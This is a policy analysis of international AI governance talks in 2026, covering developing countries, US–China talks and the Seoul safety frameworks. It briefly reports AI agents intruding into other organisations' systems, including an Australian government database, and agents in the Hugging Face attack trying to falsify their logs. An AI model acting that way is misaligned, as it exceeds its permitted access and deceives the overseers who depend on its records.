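Governments that digitise their services become more exposed to cyberattacks. Kenya's minister told the Dialogue that the country's eCitizen platform offers 22,000 government services to 13 million people, and that Kenya had begun connecting its public systems through a shared framework. Developing countries want practical benefits like these from technology, but a successful attack on such a platform could interrupt thousands of services at once. The attacker would not need to be in Kenya or to use a model that Kenya had approved.

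This reply is weaker for the least connected countries, which have fewer systems to attack. Malawi, for example, told the Dialogue that its energy supply was unreliable and its connections inadequate. The reply also doesn't change the fact that, in a small foreign ministry, work on loss of control takes staff time away from work on broadband, which many voters would prefer.

### How speculative are the risks?

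The evidence varies widely by risk and is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, the UN Scientific Panel's co-chair, told delegates that a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that had run five million times without anyone noticing the flaw. The same ability helps defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them, and Ressa said nobody in the room could guarantee which use would prevail.

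For biological weapons, the evidence is less direct. Developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, which does not show that a novice had built such a weapon with a model's help. If someone did, countries without an AI industry would still be exposed. An outbreak can reach any country with an airport, and a country with few laboratories might detect it late.

Loss of control is the most uncertain of the three. The United Nations quotes the Scientific Panel's June 2026 warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Panel also found that nobody can guarantee AI will follow instructions, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It is therefore fair to call the most extreme forms of lost control speculative, though the word doesn't fit cyberattacks well.

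The panel member who presented its work on security argued that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of structural weaknesses, limited capacity to reduce harm, and heavy reliance on foreign software. A hospital with old software and no security team, for example, may take months to fix a flaw that a bank in London fixes in a day. But another panel member said that evidence from the Global South was lacking, so for now we can say little more than that these countries may suffer most.

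### Could safety rules restrict access?

Malawi's minister described "an impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. He said good governance requires computing power, expertise and stable energy, which Malawi lacks, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards. Indonesia's minister summarized her position as "capacity before compliance".

Both complaints have merit, but they apply mainly to rules for countries and companies that use AI. If governments required frontier developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, the duty would instead fall on a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. Malawi could benefit without a testing laboratory of its own. Its companies might get the models a little later or pay a little more for them, but that would be a much smaller burden than running the tests.

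The objection is much stronger for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lesotho told the Dialogue that open models can reduce dependency and costs and let countries adapt AI to local conditions, and Pakistan also asked for access to them. However, a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. A strict rule against releasing the weights of very capable models could prevent some misuse, but it could also deprive poorer countries of the systems they can best afford to adapt.

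Namibia wanted open models that support innovation "without compromising safety". That is the right aim, but it doesn't settle where to set the limit on openness. Countries that depend on open models should have a say in that decision. It would be a poor result if developers of closed models, who may profit from such a limit, had more influence over it than those countries.

### A stake of their own

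Some people who work in developing countries argue that catastrophic risk is not a subject only for rich countries. Writing from Asia, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) say in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the UN should not leave such risks to "a handful of wealthy governments, frontier labs or Northern research institutions". They concede that policymakers in their region, who are struggling to keep pace with foreign technology, have hardly begun to discuss these risks.

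They propose a permanent group within the UN Dialogue, with members from every region and a mandate to commission independent technical assessments. Governments and researchers from the Global Majority would help define the risks instead of adopting frontier developers' definitions. Those definitions affect what testers look for. Testers working from a list of dangerous capabilities written in San Francisco may miss a weakness in a payment system that half the people in an African country use.

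Bąk and colleagues published their proposal a week before the Geneva meeting, which ended without creating such a group. They don't speak for any government, but their reasoning is close to Kenya's complaint in Geneva that countries in the Global South bear "risks and harms they did not create". Kenya used this complaint mainly to argue for more computing power and better data, but it equally supports giving these countries a say in how frontier developers test their models.

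Bąk and colleagues also connect safety to sovereignty. A government without its own experts cannot negotiate confidently with the company that supplies a frontier model, and may end up leaving its lawmaking to foreign consultants or the company itself. A regulator that cannot evaluate a model may also miss harm that later spreads to other countries.

On this view, the ability to test models serves both aims. Officials who can test a system can reject a poor product, bargain over the price and check whether it works in the local language. They can also recognise a dangerous failure and report it abroad. Several developing countries mentioned testing in their proposals. Chile, for example, suggested a multilateral network of sandboxes, which are controlled settings where countries could try out AI systems under common rules.

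The skills needed to test local AI applications only partly overlap with those needed for frontier safety. A team that can check a health chatbot in Khmer could not measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, which takes specialists and the developer's cooperation. But the team could read a developer's test report with some understanding and ask what is missing from it, which most governments cannot do today. Donors could easily spend a capacity-building budget on AI literacy courses and data centres without training a single tester, so they need to fund tester training deliberately.

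### Access to AI as common ground

The EJIL: Talk! scholars think universal access is the one recurring theme in Geneva on which the UN could secure commitments. They define universal access as access to the technology and the governance capability to set conditions on that access. It fits the UN's work on development, whereas human rights divided the participants.

Many governments outside the developing world also spoke in favour of spreading AI more widely. In the United Nations transcript, the UK describes its support for 13 AI laboratories and for tools in more than 40 African languages. The American representative wanted to share the benefits of American AI with partner countries.

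But they wanted different things. The United States was offering its companies' products, largely through bilateral agreements. Pakistan wanted shared computing power, open models and a global fund. A government can support one of these and refuse to pay for another, so the agreement may not last once negotiators discuss money, which has been scarce so far. The scholars are probably right that access is the easiest subject to agree on, but it is less clear that the UN can get anyone to provide it.

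Whether an agreement on access would help frontier safety depends on whether it lets governments set conditions, the second half of the scholars' definition. Governments that can set conditions can ask for test results before they buy a model, require suppliers to report incidents, and share what they learn with their neighbours. Access would then give poorer countries a practical reason to care about safety testing and some influence as customers. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue also stresses the need to go beyond access and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI.

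Access is more likely to displace safety in the discussions if governments promise only the technology. The Dialogue has little time, and the Group of 77 wants to judge it by what developing countries receive. Governments could announce new data centres and training places and call the meeting a success without ever discussing dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi summit came close to this. Wider access would also give more people capable models, including people who want to misuse them, while many recipient countries still had weak defences.

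Negotiators could reduce this risk when they meet in New York in May 2027. In a passage on access, they could promise that any government receiving a frontier model will also get the model's safety test results, in a form its officials can use. The Group of Friends has already asked countries to share such data. Developers would bear most of the burden, and their governments would have to say openly whether they objected.

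## How does rivalry between the United States and China affect the talks?

The United States and China each fear that limits on AI would favour the other, which makes a demanding global agreement unlikely. They also have the most to offer the developing countries, which asked in Geneva for computing power, models and money, and each is building its own group of partners. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Despite their rivalry, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents in which AI agents break into other organisations' systems, after such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026.

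### What the United States offers and refuses

The United States supports voluntary cooperation and the export of American AI, and opposes international bodies with authority over AI. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios told other governments that "the gold standard in AI is made in America" and presented American products as a way to gain "strategic autonomy", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Under the American AI Exports Program, a partner country would build its own services on American chips, cloud computing and models, and keep sensitive data within its borders. The US also planned to include partners' leading AI firms in the export packages, send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps and help finance purchases.

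The administration treats US developers in a similar way. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The process for choosing those models is classified, so other governments may never learn which ones Washington considers most sensitive.

Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people have to watch. One argument for this position is that national governments can correct a bad rule faster than 193 countries can renegotiate one, and that their voters can hold them responsible. The argument is weaker for countries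 whose voters have no say over American developers.

Brookings reads the US endorsement of the New Delhi declaration as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The groups that the United States itself has founded are of this kind.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and rare earths. Members sign a non-binding declaration. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliated countries took part.

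In July, the US invited applications for three projects under the initiative, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds that Congress had set aside for semiconductors. The initiative's plans include a digital platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by recording where they come from. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first.

The June summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other nations signed. Tanner and colleagues describe it as an agreement on a "pro-growth approach to AI". More countries signed it than joined Pax Silica, probably because it required less of them.

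Neither initiative is mainly about safety, though secure supply chains are relevant to it because a government that can trace advanced chips has a better idea of who could train a dangerous model. But Pax Silica uses that knowledge to protect its members' supplies and the American lead, so China is unlikely to see it as a neutral safety measure.

### China's alternative

China says AI governance should be global, with a central role for the UN. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 points on subjects such as infrastructure, open-source AI, common standards and help for developing countries. In one point, on safety, China proposed sorting AI risks by type and severity, building a system for testing and evaluation, and sharing information about threats. These ideas overlap with what governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the plan is not binding and leaves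 the details to later negotiations.

At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, where the US skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries, few of them African, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The organisation will probably be based in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. It could help members obtain technology and training, but as described, it would have no power to inspect developers or stop a release.

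China has made some practical proposals on safety elsewhere. In July 2026, a Chinese government research academy asked organisations around the world to pool their tools and benchmarks for evaluating large models. China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation whose eight areas include security governance. China is outside the international network of safety institutes, so shared evaluation tools could be one of the few ways for its testers to work with others.

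Some of China's leading experts share the US government's reluctance to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development came before everything else. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what people mean by loss of control. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

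### BRICS and the G20

BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance at its July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and emphasised access, national sovereignty and capacity-building. This position is close to the Group of 77's, and closer to Beijing's than to Washington's. But India hosted the summit at which the United States promoted its exports, so membership of BRICS doesn't reliably predict whose technology a country will buy.

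The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its approach to AI has changed with its host, as it has at the AI summits. South Africa set up a task force on AI and data during its 2025 presidency and promoted an AI for Africa initiative. The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November, and the others adopted a declaration without it. When the US took over the presidency for 2026, it cut the agenda to deregulation, energy and new technology, and Trump said South Africa would not be invited. Frontier safety was not the main subject under either presidency. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Miami summit in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

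### Offers from both sides

El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit less than two weeks before its UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the UN Dialogue. Costa Rica, which with Spain had led the negotiations on the Dialogue's rules, joined at the same summit. Panama also joined there, having asked the Security Council for an international regulatory framework the year before.

A small country can sign a non-binding text on supply chains and still want the UN to discuss AI. The summary that López wrote with her Estonian co-chair calls for inclusive approaches to governance and does not read like an American document. But when governments negotiate common understandings in New York in May 2027, a country that hopes for American investment may hesitate to support wording that Washington dislikes, and one that relies on Chinese help could face the same problem with Beijing.

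For a developing country, competition between suppliers can bring better terms, but each supplier carries a risk. In 2026, the Trump administration held back Anthropic's latest models. In an article that July, Cameron Kerry, who wrote the Brookings briefing with Tanner and colleagues, called this an "embargo" and argued that it had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Washington may have had good safety reasons, but a ministry that builds a health service on an American model now has to consider that Washington could block the next version. Keeping patients' data at home, as the export programme allows, would not restore access to the model.

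Access to advanced chips has become less certain too. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the US are exempt. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company. Indonesia's minister had asked in Geneva for affordable computing power and cloud services, and the rule may well make the country more dependent on foreign firms for both.

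Many Chinese models have public weights, so no government can cut off access to a copy, though the developer may stop releasing new versions. But someone has to check and maintain the model. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an obvious interest in promoting the American alternative, but a country without testers cannot easily tell whether he is right about a particular model.

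The Brookings article recommends "managed interdependence", because very few countries could build every layer of AI themselves. A government would list what it depends on, use several suppliers and insist on standards that let it switch between them. This is sensible advice, but running two systems costs more than running one, so the poorest governments would find it hardest to follow.

### How the two governments came to talk

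Washington and Beijing held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. Officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, but the meeting went badly. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

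Even so, the two countries agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. In the spring of 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were exploring new talks out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which people in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center still saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but the two sides were holding such talks within five months.

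China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was evidently not counting the 2024 meeting. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

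With AI under the trade talks, the same officials meet regularly and can bargain over several subjects at once, including the export controls that derailed the Swiss meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt discussion of runaway agents, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The new chip rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures.

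### Did the November exchange take place?

The US and Chinese governments describe their talks differently. The table's description of the Chinese agenda comes from *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media account 玉渊谭天, which cites people close to the Chinese negotiators.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
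| Agenda for November | Testing models before release; keeping human judgment in command; prompt warnings about incidents | How to define and grade serious risks; which incidents to report and how quickly; a hearing for more countries |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | No major military action without a human involved | Guarding against AI safety risks; keeping AI under human control |
| Global rules | Opposed | In favour, with the UN at the centre |

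The military agreement is the most specific result from Shenzhen, but also the least secure. Bessent described it to a television channel the next day, but VOA reports that neither side included it in a written statement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. This is hard to reconcile with his speech against global rules, unless he meant rules that each country makes for itself.

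It is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. In September, Bessent expected them to meet in Shenzhen in about two months (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*), so the leaders' conversation might count as the exchange. However, Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set a separate dialogue for 27 November. A caption to Gilad Abiri's article of 24 November in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the exchange as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place.

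### What would count as an incident?

A warning channel is useful only if both governments know when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose an American company's agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power station during a test. Engineers in China see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it is an attack. The US government could tell them it was an accident, but only if it knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. He says they would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and probably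 technical staff to handle the messages. Gong's proposal for compulsory reports would meet the first condition in China.

Even a prompt warning might not be believed. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an attack was not deliberate. Evidence such as the agent's logs would help, but it could also reveal how a company trains its models or how a government found the intrusion. The logs might also be doubted, because agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify logs.

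Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would address causes as well as consequences. Bessent's wish to compare testing practices is a step towards that, but an obligation to test would be harder to agree on because the US government's own arrangement for access before release is voluntary.

### Can two governments make AI safer for everyone?

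The case for a two-power arrangement rests mostly on speed and control. The two governments have authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier models, and they agreed on a channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack. In a larger forum, they might have spent that time deciding who should attend. Some of the dangers are specific to their relationship, such as one mistaking the other's runaway agent for an attack. A rule that begins with two countries can also spread. Chesterman thinks, for example, that the restriction on AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support.

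But speed has brought only a modest agreement so far. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks. Both governments also oppose slowing AI development for now, so they are more likely to agree on what to do after an accident than on limits that might prevent one.

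The other objection is that an accident may happen outside the United States and China. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government database, and a direct line between the two powers would not have alerted Australia. Kenya or Indonesia would be in the same position and less able to detect an intrusion on its own. The two powers may also define a serious incident in a way that suits them. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The theft of a small country's health records might not qualify, even though it would matter a great deal to that country.

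On balance, the channel is worth having even if no other country ever joins it, because a misunderstanding between the United States and China could harm everyone. It is a poor substitute for wider cooperation, since most governments would have no say in its rules and no right to its warnings. The easiest improvement would be a promise to alert any third country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Washington could make that promise without accepting global governance, and it would give Beijing a way to act on its stated wish to include more countries.

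## Have the talks changed what developers and governments do?

The talks probably changed what some developers do, though less than the number of meetings might suggest. Several companies published safety frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, as they had promised in Seoul. It is hard to prove that the promise caused this, because companies and governments that act after a summit may have planned to do so anyway. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023, two months before Bletchley. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks, so the leading developers also influenced the summit.

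If the Seoul summit mattered, companies should have published close to its deadline, signatories should have behaved differently from similar companies that did not sign, and later laws should borrow from the summit's text. These patterns would make coincidence a less likely explanation.

### Around the Paris deadline

By September 2024, four companies had published frameworks: the three above and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from around the Paris summit in February 2025 lists eleven. The new ones came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft. By May there were twelve, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By December 2025, METR had added only Nvidia to its list.

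So developers published a cluster of frameworks before the deadline and very few after it. The two counts may define a framework slightly differently, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, also dates over half of the twelve to 2025. A deadline explains this pattern better than a gradual change of attitude in the industry, which would not have stalled so soon after the summit. The timing doesn't show whether Amazon or Meta would have published a year later without the deadline.

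Many companies missed the deadline. Sixteen had signed in Seoul and four more joined later. In November 2025, eight of the twenty had still not kept their promise to publish, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

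The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It asked whether each of the original sixteen companies had publicly done everything it promised, and found that ten had not. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six got an F.

### Companies that signed and companies that did not

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports the grades that seven outside experts gave nine developers. The institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI.

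| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Five of the seven signatories in the table have a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories does. Signing may explain this pattern, but nationality explains it about as well, because both non-signatories are Chinese and Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory, has no framework either. The companies also chose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework had the least reason to refuse.

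Another problem with the comparison is that the Seoul commitments may have influenced companies that never signed them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers made their own voluntary commitments in 2024, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines". METR's page links to an article on how closely these mirror the Seoul commitments. If Seoul influenced them, it had a wider effect than the table shows, though the Chinese commitments have not led DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud to publish a framework.

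Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, because customers who download the weights can add the safety controls they need. That may be true of some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised, since Meta has also released open models and did publish one.

### How good are the frameworks?

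*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the comparison with older industries does not fully explain the low scores. The scores cover what companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse.

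The companies wrote much more about procedure than about limits. Ten of the twelve got at least half marks for explaining how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is what the thresholds in the Seoul commitments were for. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For example, a company might promise to stop if a model poses a "severe" cyber risk. If the model then finds a serious flaw in a banking system, the company can say the risk is not yet severe, and nobody outside can prove it wrong.

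G42, an Emirati company, scored 38% on governance, second only to Anthropic, for promises that include a formal risk committee and yearly external audits. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it had no framework before the Seoul summit, so the summit is more likely to have influenced its framework than theirs.

It is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of theirs into practice, but those are self-reports. Anthropic has also promised outside reviews about once a year, but these will cover only whether it follows its procedures, not whether the procedures work.

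All these graders are nonprofits. The UK's safety institute described the frameworks' common elements but did not score them, according to Stelling and colleagues. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long favoured aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but it would still have found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

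### The promise to stop

The companies' strongest promise in Seoul was to stop if a model remained too dangerous, with no exception for when competitors carried on. By July 2026, the institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. In 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". OpenAI's updated framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Such clauses can lower standards without any company breaking its own rules, because one company can relax a safeguard, a second can cite the first to do the same,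 and the first can then cite the second to relax its safeguards further.

A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops alone, it gives up its influence, and a rival with weaker safeguards may build the same model a few months later. But this was just as true in 2024, when the companies made the promise.

It is less clear that any company has broken the Seoul commitments by revising its framework. The text in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a company can weaken its framework and still comply with the letter of the commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions lacked a clear justification.

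Some frameworks have also improved. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes in more detail how its models could cause harm. The reviewers noted that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Legislators set those deadlines, so the summits contributed at most indirectly to this second round of work.

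### From promises to law

Two sets of rules now depend on company frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their commitments vaguely, since vague commitments are harder to break.

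Velasco and colleagues say that the EU code built on the commitments companies made at the summits. This is plausible, because under both, developers assess severe risks and set out in advance how they will respond. But they don't identify which parts of the code came from Seoul. Legislators could also have taken the idea directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, since researchers were already discussing in 2023 whether governments should turn company frameworks into regulation. The Seoul summit's most likely contribution was to make frameworks common enough that a law requiring them looked reasonable. There is less evidence that the G7's Hiroshima code influenced these laws.

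Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the EU code, so it must give the AI Office one. EU law may therefore let officials read a document that the public cannot. Meta declined to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it, and signing is only one way to show compliance.

Legislators have also gone further than the summits in requiring incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic wrote its reporting procedures to comply with the California and EU rules.

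### New institutions

Safety institutes are the best evidence that the talks changed what governments do. By the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore all had one, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with the British and American institutes. But both governments already cared about frontier AI, and the UK cared enough to host the first summit at Bletchley, so they might have founded similar institutes without it. The summit probably affected when the institutes were founded and encouraged them to resemble one another, which made them easier to link in a network.

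Chesterman treats the renaming of the UK and US institutes as a sign of how quickly governments lost interest in safety. The American record is more mixed. The US institute agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their models before release, and in May 2026, under its new name, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies had promised at Bletchley to support this kind of outside evaluation. But Tanner and colleagues report that the executive order of June 2026 gives the Treasury and two security agencies the leading role in voluntary early access to models. The standards agency that houses the institute is only consulted, and it is unclear whether the new arrangement will connect to the institute's tests.

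Among developing countries, Kenya is the clearest case of the talks changing what an institution does. Its institute has analysed how AI agents behave in Kiswahili because it belongs to the international network, which grew out of the plans leaders made in Seoul. The talks therefore gave the institute work to do, but this doesn't show that they caused Kenya to create it. India announced its institute between the Seoul and Paris summits, but it may have done so for domestic reasons.

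It is unclear whether any developing country has changed a law because of the talks. The World Internet Conference lists AI policies from China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, but does not connect them to the summits. Stronger evidence would be a bill that cites a summit text, or a minister telling parliament that the government is acting on one.

### Do talks matter if nobody enforces them?

Sceptics can point out that governments have produced many texts that welcome or reaffirm earlier ones, and that almost none are binding. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that OpenAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, opposed SB 53. The bill required roughly what OpenAI had already promised, so opposing it gives others reason to doubt the promise.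 The update to the International AI Safety Report also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

The events of 2026 support the sceptics too. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Each step involved only one company or at most two governments acting on their own authority, and none required a summit declaration.

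Whoever has direct control will act first in almost any emergency, so a fairer test of the talks is whether they improve preparation beforehand. Velasco and colleagues argue that they do, because regular meetings create deadlines, push senior executives to give safety more attention, and strengthen the safety teams inside companies. An engineer who wants more time for testing has a better case if her employer has promised a framework to two governments by a certain date. Some of the authors work for organisations with a stake in the summit series, including Google DeepMind, and they assert most of these effects rather than test them. They wrote before the Paris summit, and the cluster of frameworks around its deadline has since given their argument some support.

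In the later statements from Paris and New Delhi, governments gave frontier developers no new deadline for improving their frameworks. Governments could, for example, have asked every signatory to publish measurable thresholds within a year. Without a deadline, the companies that had published nothing had little reason to hurry.

The weakening of the pause pledges may make the talks more important. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that slowing down or pausing should be an option, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would back a pause too, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. The companies have not said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. They could not settle these questions among themselves, because a pause that includes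 Chinese companies and allows outsiders to check on them would need the agreement of the US and Chinese governments.

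## Should the talks be small, universal or split into two tracks?

A pause of the kind Demis Hassabis described would need only a few governments to agree but would affect every country. People who have tried to redesign the talks disagree about how to handle this. Velasco and colleagues would split the AI summits in two, with a small group for advanced AI and a larger one for public benefits. Two researchers at New York University want all UN members to negotiate a single agreement. Others think the UN should connect existing bodies without writing new rules.

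### A track for the leading AI countries

France expected more than 90 countries at the Paris summit and had added subjects such as the future of work. Writing shortly before it, Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to stay focused on the most capable systems, but thought that dealing only with safety might look too negative and put some countries off.

One proposal was to split the talks into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, which is roughly the same as frontier AI, and Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest.

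They suggest four criteria for Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, its authority over companies that build the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts, and the regulation it has or is developing. They don't specify how many of these a country must meet. They list the EU and 15 countries as likely members: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

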